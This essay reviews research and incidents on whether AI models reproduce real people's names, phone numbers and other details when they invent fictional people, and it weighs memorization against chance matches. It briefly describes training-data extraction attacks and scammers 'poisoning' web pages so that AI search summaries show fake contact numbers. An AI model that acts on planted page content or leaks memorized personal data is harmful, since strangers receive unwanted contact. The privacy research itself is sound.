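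It is hard to tell how many of the 2,074 were memorized, and some could be chance matches. The paper doesn't define "real", although the natural reading is that the detail appears in mC4, and it doesn't estimate how many matches would occur by chance. That would depend on what share of the numbers the model could write are real. If a model wrote ten-digit numbers completely at random, the training data would have to contain 28 million different ten-digit numbers for 0.28% of the model's numbers to match. With eight-digit numbers, which some countries use, 280,000 would be enough. Models also learn which area codes exist, which makes chance matches more likely, and the prompts for phone numbers ended in a country code, which makes them slightly more likely again.

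The researchers give two reasons for thinking that these matches are not a serious privacy problem. First, many of the details were generic, such as email addresses beginning with "info" or "service", which belong to organisations. This is a good reason, although it applies better to email addresses than to phone numbers. Second, the models had not completed any of these real details in the earlier tests. This is much less reassuring than it sounds, because those tests covered only about 49,000 people, and the largest model got only 527 email addresses and 118 phone numbers right. If the training data contained millions of other phone numbers, a model could have memorized many of them without any appearing in both sets of results.

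A real phone number on its own would also do limited harm. In a synthetic profile, it would normally appear beside an invented name, so the likely result is a nuisance call to a stranger.

### Would larger models leak more?

The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, and all three models come from an older generation than today's chatbots. Larger models memorized more readily in both the GPT-2 experiments and *Hubble*. Results from small models could therefore underestimate the risk from the large commercial models people now use to invent characters.

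The mGPT results give mixed support for this. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 527 email addresses when prompted with passages from the training data, compared with 364 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. But when the researchers asked for lists, the larger model produced fewer real email addresses than the smaller one and only 3% more real phone numbers. A larger model may have memorized more details without producing them more often when it isn't given the original text. Two models are too few to establish a trend, particularly when chance might account for some of the matches.

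Another reason for caution is that the two larger models divide their capacity among 61 languages, so they may have memorized less of any one language than an English model of the same size. The researchers did repeat some of their analysis on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using the Enron emails, and report that this supported their conclusion about cues. Their study doesn't cover memorization during later stages of training, such as the instruction tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, and it doesn't include the more specialised attacks on personal information.

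Commercial chatbots may also pose less risk than mGPT because their developers can train them to refuse requests for private details or to use obviously fictional numbers. But the attack on ChatGPT recovered memorized text despite its chatbot training, so a model that gives no real phone numbers in ordinary answers may still have memorized some.

### How much do chatbots copy in ordinary writing?

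Aerni and colleagues tested developers' claim that models rarely reproduce training data in normal use. They wrote or collected 3,696 harmless prompts for 15 kinds of task and gave them to 2024 versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. The tasks covered creative writing (such as a satire about bad coffee), expository writing (such as a software tutorial) and argumentative writing (such as a film review). None of the developers had disclosed their training data, so the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of public web text from before March 2022. This gives a lower bound on how much training data the models reproduced, because they had probably also trained on newer pages and private sources.

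The researchers counted a stretch of text as copied if at least 50 consecutive characters appeared somewhere in the web collection, excluding anything already in the prompt. By this measure, the copied share of an average answer ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to more than 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Some of that was stock phrasing, since 50 characters is only about eight or nine English words. The shares were similar in about 73,000 real conversations from two public datasets, although those conversations involved older models.

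The amount of copying depended heavily on the task. Expository writing contained three to ten times as much copied text as creative writing, and encyclopedia entries averaged over 27% copied text. Half of the stories written from prompts on a Reddit fiction forum contained no copied stretch. But in half of the fictional travel blog posts, which the team also classed as creative, more than 5% of the text was copied.

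That difference could matter for synthetic people. A character in a short story is closest to the Reddit fiction, where copying was rare, while a professional biography or medical record follows conventions more like those of an encyclopedia entry. If the same pattern holds, a model would reuse more existing text in a formal profile than in a story about the same person. But much of that text might be harmless phrasing about education or symptoms, and Aerni and colleagues did not count personal details.

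About 2.5% of the answers contained a copied stretch of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000, which is long enough for a complete short biography. At that rate, a collection of 1.4 million texts would contain about 140 such texts. In the most extreme answers, nearly all of the text existed online, often in pieces from several pages.

To find out how much of the overlap came from memorization, the researchers asked each model for news articles about real events from before and after its training data ended. The copied share was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Journalists reuse many phrases, so an article about an event the model can't know about will still match some older articles. The extra overlap for the earlier events is evidence that the models also drew on articles about those events.

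The team also compared the chatbots with people who had written stories, explanations and film reviews online after the models' training data ended. At least half of the human texts of each kind contained no copied stretch of 50 characters, while the models' median share of copied text was as high as 7.5% on some tasks. The human average for film reviews was over 7%, but the researchers trace this to a few reviewers who plagiarised others' reviews. The other writers evidently copied much less than the chatbots did.

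A 50-character threshold can miss personal details and count text that contains none. The line "Marian Holt, piano tuner, Dayton, Ohio 937-555-0142" is 51 characters long, so it would just count as copied if it appeared online verbatim. Her phone number is only 12 characters, so a model could reproduce it in an otherwise original profile without affecting the measured overlap. A common phrase about having a passion for music would count, though it reveals nothing about anyone. The study therefore shows that chatbots reproduce web text even when nobody is trying to extract it, but its percentages don't measure how often they leak personal details.

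### Strangers' numbers given out as business contacts

When a chatbot gives out a private phone number, it may have memorized the number, copied it from a page it just looked up, or made up digits that happen to be in use. If the chatbot chooses digits evenly, made-up numbers should reach a different person nearly every time. If the number came from a live search, somebody can usually find the source page. A memorized number should recur even when the chatbot has no web access.

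In June 2025, a man in the UK asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number, according to OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of memorization. Many possible phone numbers are in use, so a chatbot that makes them up will regularly produce somebody's real number, and people notice only those cases. A web search could also have picked the wrong number off a page, although a successful search should have found the right one, since train companies publish their contact details.

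Repeated calls are harder to attribute to chance. *AI gave me your number* (Cuthbertson, 2026) describes someone who received calls for over a month from strangers who had all found the number through Google's AI. They wanted help with everything from legal advice to getting back into a locked home. The Israeli software developer who began getting customer service calls had a similar experience with Gemini. Neither pattern looks like a series of independent random numbers, but a web page listing the wrong number could explain repeated calls as well as memorization could.

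Eileen Guo's May 2026 article on the problem for *MIT Technology Review* also covered work by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student, and her collaborators Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes this as ongoing research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. Anyone looking up a particular person has to identify that person to the chatbot, which is a strong cue. A correct answer would show that the chatbot could find or remember the details, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether they might appear in a fictional profile.

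*Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini as saying that scammers have planted fake customer service numbers online, which Google's AI summaries then displayed. Cuthbertson calls such attacks "poisoning". They exploit live searches and need no memorization, because the AI system only has to read the planted page. They don't explain well why uninvolved people get calls, since scammers want the calls to come to them.

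### The Spanish engineer

The most detailed case is that of Fernando, who received at least eight misdirected calls and messages in three months after both Gemini and ChatGPT gave out his number. Pérez Colomé, who first reported the story in the Spanish newspaper *El País* in November 2026, writes that a pharmacy customer sent Fernando a screenshot of Gemini's answer. Others contacted him about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo or a car wash. Fernando came to doubt that the models were making the number up, because the calls and messages kept coming.

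A short calculation supports his doubt, at least if "making it up" means choosing digits evenly. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, so there are at most 200 million of them. Suppose that chatbots gave out ten million wrong Spanish mobile numbers in those three months, with every possible number equally likely. Fernando's number would have had about a 5% chance of appearing even once. A newspaper would write about whichever number came up most often, so a fairer test is the chance that any number would appear eight times, which is less than one in a million. Fernando could not trace every message to a chatbot, so the true count could be lower than eight. It could also be higher, because most people who receive a wrong number probably never use it.

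The calculation doesn't apply if José Hernández-Orallo is right that models favour some sequences of digits. A strong enough bias could lead a model to produce the same number many times even if no page contained it.

Petrini suggested instead that the number came from business pages, but the businesses had no apparent connection, as Elia notes in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (2026). That counts against the simplest version of Petrini's explanation. If an old pharmacy page had listed the number, a model that had memorized the page should have given it out only for pharmacies, and not for bicycles and mangoes as well. The explanation fits better if the number appeared on many unrelated pages, for example as the sample contact in a website template. A common source on the web would also fit the fact that two companies' models were involved. But that fact doesn't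 rule out Hernández-Orallo's explanation, because models that learn from much of the same text could tend to produce similar digits.

Live retrieval looks less likely because Radar Digital reports that a conventional Google search for the number found nothing. This isn't conclusive, since a page could have disappeared or shown the number in an unusual format. A more informative test would be to ask the same models for business contacts many times with web search switched off. If Fernando's number still appeared, it would have come from the models themselves. Comparing its probability with that of similar Spanish numbers could then show how much more likely the models were to produce it, but a high probability alone would not show whether they had memorized it from a page.

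In all these incidents, people wanted the number of a real business and believed the answer. The chatbots were supposed to give a true number, whereas a model inventing a person can use any digits. It might therefore use memorized numbers less often, or it might use them just as often without anyone noticing, because hardly anyone calls a fictional character's number.

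## What does a model produce when asked to invent a person?

When someone asks a chatbot to invent a person, it usually picks from a small set of characters. In *AI Names*, the blogger Voss describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, 100 times for the name of a software developer in a novel and getting "Marcus Chen" every time. When he asked for a woman living in York, all 100 answers had the first name Eleanor. The names for plumbers varied more, but 17 of them were Mario Castellano.

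Researchers use the term mode collapse for a model's tendency to give the same few answers when many are possible. This has two opposite effects on privacy. A model that keeps inventing a software developer named Marcus Chen has fewer chances to copy an obscure person's details from its training data, but it will keep matching every real software developer with that name.

### The same few characters

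In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) ran a broader test on Claude, GPT and Gemini models. They used 30 prompts for a single fictional expert, such as a marine biologist or the lead author of an invented paper, and another 30 for a pair, such as two scientists who share a laboratory. The table shows the share of each Claude model's answers that contained the names "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen".

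| Claude model | Vasquez, single expert | Vasquez, pair | Chen, pair | Both, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

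With only 30 prompts in each set, one answer changes the result by about three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The overall decline is fairly clear. Brzozowski and Chung attribute it to deliberate suppression of the names in newer models, but a change in training data could have had the same effect. The name Marcus Chen appeared in at most 6% of the answers about a single expert, so in this test it appeared mainly alongside Elena Vasquez. Across the nine models, the two names appeared together in 26 answers, about twice as many as expected if the models had chosen them independently.

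The other companies' models used different names most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about a single expert, and paired it with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers about two. The GPT models' most common name was Elara Voss, which peaked at 23% and was not regularly paired with any other name.

Stories are just as repetitive. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models write 20,000 stories in response to five very similar requests, such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. More than half of the stories by Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Users had noticed the pattern too. Dellinger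 (2026), in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*, credits the software engineer Daniel May with first spotting the name Elias Thorne.

A request as bare as "Write a story" invites a default answer, but more detailed instructions don't solve the problem. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. Each main prompt gave the model five pictures or words to work into the plot. To measure repetition, the researchers calculated the probability that two randomly chosen characters by the same model share a name:

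sum over all names of c × (c − 1) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

where c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of named characters. Without any attempt to increase variety, the average was 7.3%. A model would score about that if 27 of every 100 characters had the same name and the other 73 all had different ones.

Name frequencies in the stories differed from those in the civil registry. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the registry. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births.

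### Different profiles, similar people

Invented people lack variety in personality as well as in name. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 detailed profiles, built from 26 kinds of attribute such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The models answered a 44-question personality test in character, and the researchers compared the results with those of 2,058 real Americans. A real respondent had a match if at least one synthetic person's results were as close to theirs as those of their near neighbours among the other humans. Between 6% and 80% of the real respondents had a match, depending on the model.

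Increasing the number of synthetic people from 50 to 1,100 barely improved this. The models also left out many of the details they had received. When they introduced themselves in character, they stated their gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. The study didn't include GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Why these names?

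Hamilton and Mimno found that frequency in the training data does not explain why models favor the 11 words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The words were also rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, an open model whose training data is public.

That left post-training, the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. OLMo 3's post-training data contained 78,958 stories, but only 3,053 (3.8%) included any of the 11 words. "Elias" appeared there 53 times per million words, compared with 2,428 in the generated stories. The share of stories with any of the words did rise during post-training, from 3.0% in the first stage, where the model learns from example answers, to 10.9% in the last, where it learns from rewards.

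Hamilton and Mimno suggest that chatbots learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and fall back on the harmless stories. They didn't test this. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say the study traced the pattern to its source documents. That goes too far, because nobody retrained the model without those 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappeared.

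Brzozowski and Chung discuss a more specific theory by Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in the descriptions of 26 books in a science fiction dataset. That might explain where Gemini models got the surname, but it hardly explains why one of them used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers.

### Is a favourite name a memorized person?

A model learns the names it uses most often from its training, but those names aren't records of particular people. If a model had memorized a real Elena Vasquez, her name should tend to appear with the same occupation, employer and town. AI-written websites give the name to a volcano expert, a logician at MIT and a member of a clinic's staff. In every case they document, Brzozowski and Chung found no real person with the given name working in the stated field at the stated institution.

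Some stock names could originally have come from real researchers. Hamilton and Mimno's results make this a little more plausible, since they suggest that a small amount of post-training data can have a large effect. But a name without the person's other details would reveal very little. If the name is as common as Elena Vasquez, removing any one person with that name from the training data probably wouldn't change the model's output, so the match would be coincidental under the counterfactual test.

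Voss's own surname is a harder case. He noticed that Claude kept giving characters his surname and at first suspected that it somehow had access to his name. The suspicion was reasonable, because Voss is not an especially common surname, and repeated matches would be very unlikely if Claude were choosing from all surnames.

But Claude was not choosing from all surnames. Voss searched the web and found that other people often got "Voss" too. In his later tests, 40 of the 100 spaceship pilots had the surname, as did 10 of the 100 characters he requested simply as "the protagonist". None of the plumbers, software developers or residents of York did. Information about him would not clearly explain why Claude used the surname mainly for pilots. The GPT models' Elara Voss also suggests a broader association between the surname and fiction. Brzozowski and Chung cite a theory that this association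 comes partly from Lilian Voss, a character in the video game *World of Warcraft*.

A user who sees a single profile with their own surname can't tell whether the model gives that surname to everyone. Voss could only find out by looking at other people's results. A software developer called Marcus Chen would have even more reason for suspicion, because Claude would get both his name and his occupation right every time. A profile that correctly links two facts about someone is normally harder to attribute to chance than a shared name, but when the profile describes a stock character, the match may not be evidence of memorization.

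Mode collapse probably lowers the risk for people who don't have a stock name. In the earlier example, a model that invented Marian Holt once in 100,000 profiles had about a 75% chance of writing her real phone number in a collection of 1.4 million profiles. If the model favors stock names and invents her only once in 10 million profiles, the chance falls to 1.4%.

The protection is incomplete because a model could put a memorized phone number next to a stock name. If José Hernández-Orallo is right that models produce some sequences of digits more often than others, then mode collapse also affects phone numbers, and it caused the calls to Fernando, the Spanish engineer, while protecting millions of other people with Spanish numbers.

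### When fake experts share a real person's name

Stock names cause a different problem for people who have them. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 fake papers on Zenodo, a public research repository run by CERN. The papers named journals that don't exist and gave false publication dates, and nearly all received their official identifiers in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the researchers had searched for the journals and not for any author.

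Fake experts named Elena Vasquez have also appeared outside academic publishing. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes Research Gold, a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work. It listed Elena Vasquez as its founder and lead methodologist, and removed her after 404 Media reported on the company. A false Facebook rumour quoted a non-existent "Dr. Elena Vasquez" as saying that Alex Pretti, a nurse killed by US Border Patrol agents, had lost his job over misconduct.

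Neither source identifies a real Elena Vasquez who was harmed as a result. But a real researcher with that name could easily find fake papers mixed with her own in search results, or have to explain to an employer that she didn't write them. She could also receive messages meant for other people. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), which describes a collection of 100,000 synthetic profiles, reports that realistic email addresses can match accounts in leaked databases. A model that gives thousands of test users the same name could give many of them the same real person's address.

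### Does forcing variety bring real people back?

Many makers of synthetic people try hard to avoid mode collapse, because a survey of 1,000 near-identical characters is not much use. Their efforts could remove some of the protection that mode collapse gives real people. Most people whose details a model has memorized are not among the characters it usually invents, so pushing it towards less typical output might make it more likely to reproduce them.

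One way to get more variety is to use a base model, which has not gone through post-training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) cites several studies of the diversity that models lose in post-training. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how much training text three base models reproduce under different prompts, checking every output against the full training data. With no prompt, 41.4% of the texts by OLMo 3 contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from its training data. When the researchers gave the models the opening of a real training document, a standard attack, the figure was between 9.0% and 13.6%.

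Most of the long copied passages were licences, computer code and other standard text. A request for a fictional person is more like an everyday sentence than an empty prompt, and everyday sentences led to a long copied passage less than 1% of the time. The result for text that appeared only once in the training data is more worrying. Comma, a smaller model, produced a long passage of this kind in 6.6% of the texts it wrote without a prompt, compared with 5.1% under the attack. Some of these passages may be mostly standard text with an unusual detail or two. Barmina and colleagues didn't look specifically for personal details, and they warn against applying their results to chatbots without further tests.

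A developer can also make the choice of each token more random. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), random sampling extracted over 800 times as many email addresses as always taking the most probable token. Commercial chatbots already use random sampling, so the comparison is little evidence of the effect of raising randomness above the usual level.

Developers can also ask for unusual people directly. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Generators* that a prompt for "diverse personas" typically produced clusters of stereotypes. They instead used an automated search to improve the program that writes the prompts, rewarding versions whose synthetic people gave more widely spread answers to questionnaires. The program first assigns each person a position on scales of opinion or preference, including extreme positions, and a model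 then fills in the details.

An unusual combination of job and place might identify a real person, though an unusual combination of opinions rarely does by itself. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a bank of 743,010 synthetic people with 575 occupations in 599 regions. A filter removed near-duplicate descriptions and limited the number of people in each category. With so many combinations, some of the synthetic people will probably resemble real people by chance, regardless of what the models have memorized.

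Mozo Quesada and colleagues provide the best evidence on what replaces a model's favourite names. They compared several ways of making names more varied. Telling a model to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning its 20 favourite names reduced the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to about 1.6%, but new favourites emerged. One model began to use "Hemlock", and another produced "Zorvath" 78 times. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US Social Security records fell from 52% to 20%. The bans seem to have pushed models towards made-up names more than towards real people.

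A more effective method had the model write the story with blanks for the names, propose five sets of names and estimate a probability for each. Software then chose one set at random according to those probabilities. This reduced repetition by 89% and kept more real first names (43% in English). Also rejecting names that had become too common raised the reduction to 95%. A greater variety of realistic names should make it more likely that a character shares a real person's name, but the researchers didn't check surnames or other details against real people.

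Variety does not necessarily expose memorized people, because a model may not have memorized the details of the people it rarely invents. A model usually doesn't memorize details it has seen only once, so most people who appear once or twice online should be fairly safe, even if a varied collection happens to include someone with their name. The people most at risk are probably obscure people whose details appear on many pages, such as someone whose phone number is the contact for a widely copied piece of software.

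No published study seems to have measured whether forcing variety makes invented people more likely to contain a real person's details. Checks of finished profiles, such as the one Kim and colleagues ran on their deliberately varied collection, don't include a repetitive collection for comparison. OLMo 3 would be a good model for testing this because its training data is public. Researchers could have it invent the same number of people with and without a method for increasing variety, then count how many phone numbers and correct links between a name and another detail from each set appear in the training data.

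## Do invented profiles match real people when someone checks?

The most direct check so far found no real person who matched any of about 1,100 invented profiles. Kim and colleagues had two AI systems search the web for matches to profiles from *Privasis*, their collection of 1.4 million invented records. The result suggests that such profiles rarely copy people who are easy to find online. It is much weaker evidence about private individuals, whom a web search usually can't find.

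### How Kim and colleagues built and checked the profiles

Each profile began with a first name from the Social Security list and an age, income class and blood type that software picked at random. A language model then filled in the surname, sex, ethnicity, citizenship, phone number, email address, username, web address, passport number and another ID number, and added a life event. The prompt included instructions to be creative and to make the entries realistic and consistent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 68% of the records and GPT-4.1 Mini another 22%. Although the first names came from an American list, about 95% of the profiles described people from outside the United States.

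The researchers gave the name, age, sex, citizenship, phone number, email address and web addresses from each of 100 profiles to Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, a Google tool that runs many web searches and writes a report. The table shows the results.

| Gemini's answer | Profiles | Result of the researchers' own review |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible people | 15 | 8 had the same name and 7 a similar one, but other details didn't fit |
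| An exact match | 3 | Name, sex and nationality fitted, but age and contact details were far off |
| Fabricated | 77 | No review described |
| Incomplete or off topic | 5 | No review described |

None of the web addresses worked. In a larger check, GPT-5 searched the web for 1,000 profiles and classified none of them as real.

Kim and colleagues rejected the three supposed exact matches partly because the ages were wrong. The wrong contact details are a much better reason, because software had picked the ages at random and they are no evidence of what the model had memorized. If a model had memorized the details of a real Marian Holt, who is 52, it might still write her surname and phone number when given the first name Marian and a random age of 31. A checker would then count the wrong age against a match. Random ages give the real Marian Holt some protection, because the profile is wrong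 about her, but they also make memorization harder to detect.

Kim and colleagues conclude more than their evidence supports. They write in their ethics statement that manual verification confirmed that no generated profile corresponds to an actual person, but the only manual review they describe covers the 18 profiles for which Gemini had suggested somebody. They also describe the profiles as "hallucinated rather than memorized from training data". A web search can't establish that, because it doesn't show what the models were trained on.

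### What zero matches in 1,000 can rule out

Suppose a share p of all the profiles match real people, and the checker notices every match. The chance of finding none in a random sample of 1,000 is then (1 − p)^1,000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%

Statisticians call this a 95% upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer. *Privasis* contains 1,414,871 records, so if each record counts as a separate profile, 0.3% is about 4,200 profiles. The true number of matches may well be zero, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to rule out 4,200. Based on the 95 profiles for which Gemini gave a usable answer, the limit is much higher, at 3.1%, or about 44,000 profiles.

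Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take a larger sample, about 30,000 checks without a match. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, puts the cost of having an AI agent fact-check one article at about 18 cents. At that price, 30,000 checks would cost roughly $5,400.

But a larger sample doesn't help with matches that the checker can't detect. If the checker detects only a share s of the real matches, the upper limit becomes 0.3% ÷ s. *Privasis* could then contain up to about 8,500 matching profiles if the checker detects half of them, and up to about 42,000 if it detects a tenth. If the checker never recognises private individuals, the check sets no upper limit on matches to them.

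Kim and colleagues don't report an estimate of s. They could have measured it by mixing in the details of, say, 100 real volunteers, including some with hardly any online presence, and counting how many GPT-5 identified. Zero matches in 1,000 would be strong evidence if GPT-5 had identified 90 of the volunteers, but very weak evidence if it had identified only five.

### Who would a web search miss?

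A search can miss a private person whose details appear only on a deleted page or in a directory that search engines don't index. The model may still have trained on those details. *ProfileFoundry*, the collection of 100,000 synthetic profiles, includes no check for resemblance to people who aren't notable. Its stated reasons are that no comprehensive register of such people exists that researchers could responsibly use, and that building one would create its own privacy risks.

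A rough calculation suggests that Gemini missed many people. In a country of 300 million, about 300 people would have a full name shared by one person in a million. If ages were spread evenly over 80 years, between three and four of them, on average, would also be the right age. With a complete population register, a checker would find at least one person with the right name, age and citizenship for about 98% of such profiles. Gemini suggested anyone for only 18 of the 100.

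The real gap is probably smaller. Many *Privasis* profiles describe citizens of smaller countries, and the models may have paired first names and surnames in combinations that hardly anybody has. Gemini may also have found namesakes and left them out because nothing else about them matched the profile. Even so, the search probably missed most of the people who share a profile's basic details.

Recognising a match seems easier than finding one. *ProfileFoundry* describes a test in which three models had to decide whether two records shown to them belonged to the same person. When the records contained enough evidence, the models were right at least 95% of the time. When they didn't, Grok 4.3 still declared a match in 0.6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 7.5% and Kimi K2.6 in 38%. Gemini's three mistaken matches fit this pattern and show why human review was worthwhile.

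Searches can also turn up pages about people who don't exist. Fake experts with stock names now appear on real websites, and Brzozowski and Chung found an AI-written author biography for "Lyra Embrerlyn", a pen name with 88 books on Amazon. A checker might mistake such a page for proof that a profile describes a real person.

### One real detail in an invented profile

Kim and colleagues asked whether each profile as a whole described a real person, but a profile that matches no one can still contain a real person's phone number. When researchers asked the largest mGPT model for lists of phone numbers, 0.28% of them were real. At that rate, 1,000 profiles would contain about three real numbers. Even if GPT-5 is right that none of the 1,000 people exists, about three strangers might get calls meant for the invented people.

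Gemini had the phone numbers and email addresses to search for, and no email address matched in the 15 cases with several candidates. But a search can miss phone numbers just as it can miss people. The OECD recorded an incident in which Meta's assistant gave out a private number as a train company's. That number would probably pass a whole-profile check if it appeared next to an invented name.

OECD's *AI-Generated WeChat IDs Lead to Privacy Breaches and Unsolicited Contacts* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI services, including the chatbot Doubao, generated "virtual" IDs for the messaging app WeChat. Some of these made-up IDs belonged to real users, who then received friend requests from strangers. The entry doesn't establish whether the models had memorized the IDs. Coincidence is quite plausible, because WeChat has more than a billion users and many natural-looking IDs are already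 taken.

### How many matches would chance alone produce?

Even a perfect checker would find some real people who match invented profiles by coincidence. The expected number of matches per profile is the size of the population multiplied by the share of people who have each trait. Suppose the population is 300 million, one person in a million has the name, one in 80 is the right age and one in 400 lives in the right town. The result is

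300,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/80 × 1/400 ≈ 0.009

That is about 9,400 matches in a million profiles. (One in 400 means a place with 750,000 people, so "town" here means an area closer in size to Dayton with its suburbs.) The number varies enormously depending on which facts have to match, as the table shows.

| Facts that must match | Expected matches in a million profiles |
|---|---|
| Name, age and town | 9,400 |
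| Name, age, town and an illness that 1 in 300 people have | 31 |
| Name, age, town and a job that 1 in 50,000 people have | 0.2 |

A collection of a million profiles could list the correct illness for about 31 real people by chance, but it would be unlikely to include even one piano tuner with the same name, age and town as a real one.

These calculations treat the traits as independent, which they aren't. Surnames cluster in particular regions and first names in particular generations, so a model that picks typical names for a place and an age group will produce more coincidences than the table shows. The results depend just as much on the estimate of how common the names are. If the model tends to use names that one person in 100,000 has, the expected number of matches on name, age and town rises to about 94,000.

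*ProfileFoundry* counts how often invented people match real ones by coincidence. Its 100,000 people came from a program that follows fixed rules and draws on name lists and population tables, not from a language model, so memorization by a model can't explain any match. The researchers compared them with 683,897 fairly well-known people in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. They flagged 342 synthetic people who shared a full name and either a birth year or a birth city with someone in that group. The comparison used a compressed index that occasionally gives false alarms, but these should account for only about 20 of the 342. The rest are probably coincidences, and the comparison covered less than 0.01% of the world's population.

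A match on a few common traits is therefore not evidence of memorization by itself. Evidence would require more matches than expected by chance, which is hard to establish if the chance rate is a guess. Suppose a checker with perfect information found 9,700 matches in a million profiles, when 9,400 were expected. Random variation would rarely produce a difference of 300. But if the names were 10% more common than estimated, the expected number should have been about 940 higher, which would more than explain the difference.

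### Claims based on how the data was made

Many makers of synthetic profiles don't check them against real people, but argue that the profiles are safe because no real person's data went into them. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) describe their method as "fully privacy-preserving" because it requires no real data. They had GPT-4 invent 300 people from a few handwritten examples, then had models write more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments in character. Humans checked the profiles for diversity and consistency, but the researchers don't report comparing them with real people.

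Their argument overlooks GPT-4's training data, although the same paper warns that models may reproduce personal data from their training. A real person's details could get into a profile that way without anybody supplying them. The risk in this dataset is probably small. Each profile has eight traits, such as age, occupation, birthplace and income, with no name or contact details, so it could reveal a real person only through an unusual combination of traits.

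Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) state that the examples in *PersonaBench*, a test of how well AI assistants understand their users, "do not represent real people". They combined randomly generated names with one-sentence descriptions from a public collection, then had GPT-4o fill in the rest of each profile. The random names are a safeguard because they separate a person's name from anything the descriptions might reveal, but they don't prevent GPT-4o from adding a memorized detail afterwards.

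Some real material did go into the profiles and conversations. The makers of the public collection had a model describe who might have written a given passage, so some descriptions may reflect a real author. Tan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o real news stories as background for about a fifth of the conversations between characters. News stories often name real people, who could then appear in the conversations, but these people would already be in the news.

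Kim and colleagues similarly argue from their method that any resemblance to real people is "purely coincidental". Their web searches didn't test that claim about cause. *ProfileFoundry* is more careful. It says its screening neither guarantees privacy nor proves that its profiles resemble nobody, even though its method leaves much less room for memorization than a language model does.

### Do other kinds of invented text contain real people?

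Huang and colleagues had seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, write thousands of false news articles. An AI agent with web access then checked whether the people, contacts, publications and institutions in them were real. In articles written without a source text, most of the real names belonged to institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve. The invented ones were concentrated among the people and contacts the articles cited.

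This fits the idea that models usually make up a person for the role of an unknown expert but use a real name for a famous institution. But the agent could only search public pages, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so it had the same difficulty with private people as the *Privasis* check and may have classified some obscure real people as invented. The prompts also asked for convincing news, which calls for real names more than a request for a fictional character does.

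### What would a decisive test look like?

A decisive test would compare invented profiles with the model's training text instead of current search results, which requires a model with public training data. The test would also have to measure directly how often profiles match real people by chance. The best way to do that is with a second model that never trained on those people.

Researchers could start by finding 20,000 private individuals whose names and phone numbers appear together in the training text. Some should appear on one page and others on hundreds, to show how the risk depends on repetition. They would randomly divide these people into groups A and B, then train two otherwise identical models, one without any pages about group A and the other without any pages about group B. Wei and colleagues trained similar pairs for *Hubble*, one model with their inserted texts and one without.

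Both models would then go through the same chatbot training and invent, say, ten million people each in response to ordinary requests that name nobody. Software would search the profiles for linked facts, such as a full name with the right phone number. For group A, the result would be

memorized matches = matches from the model trained with group A − matches from the model trained without it

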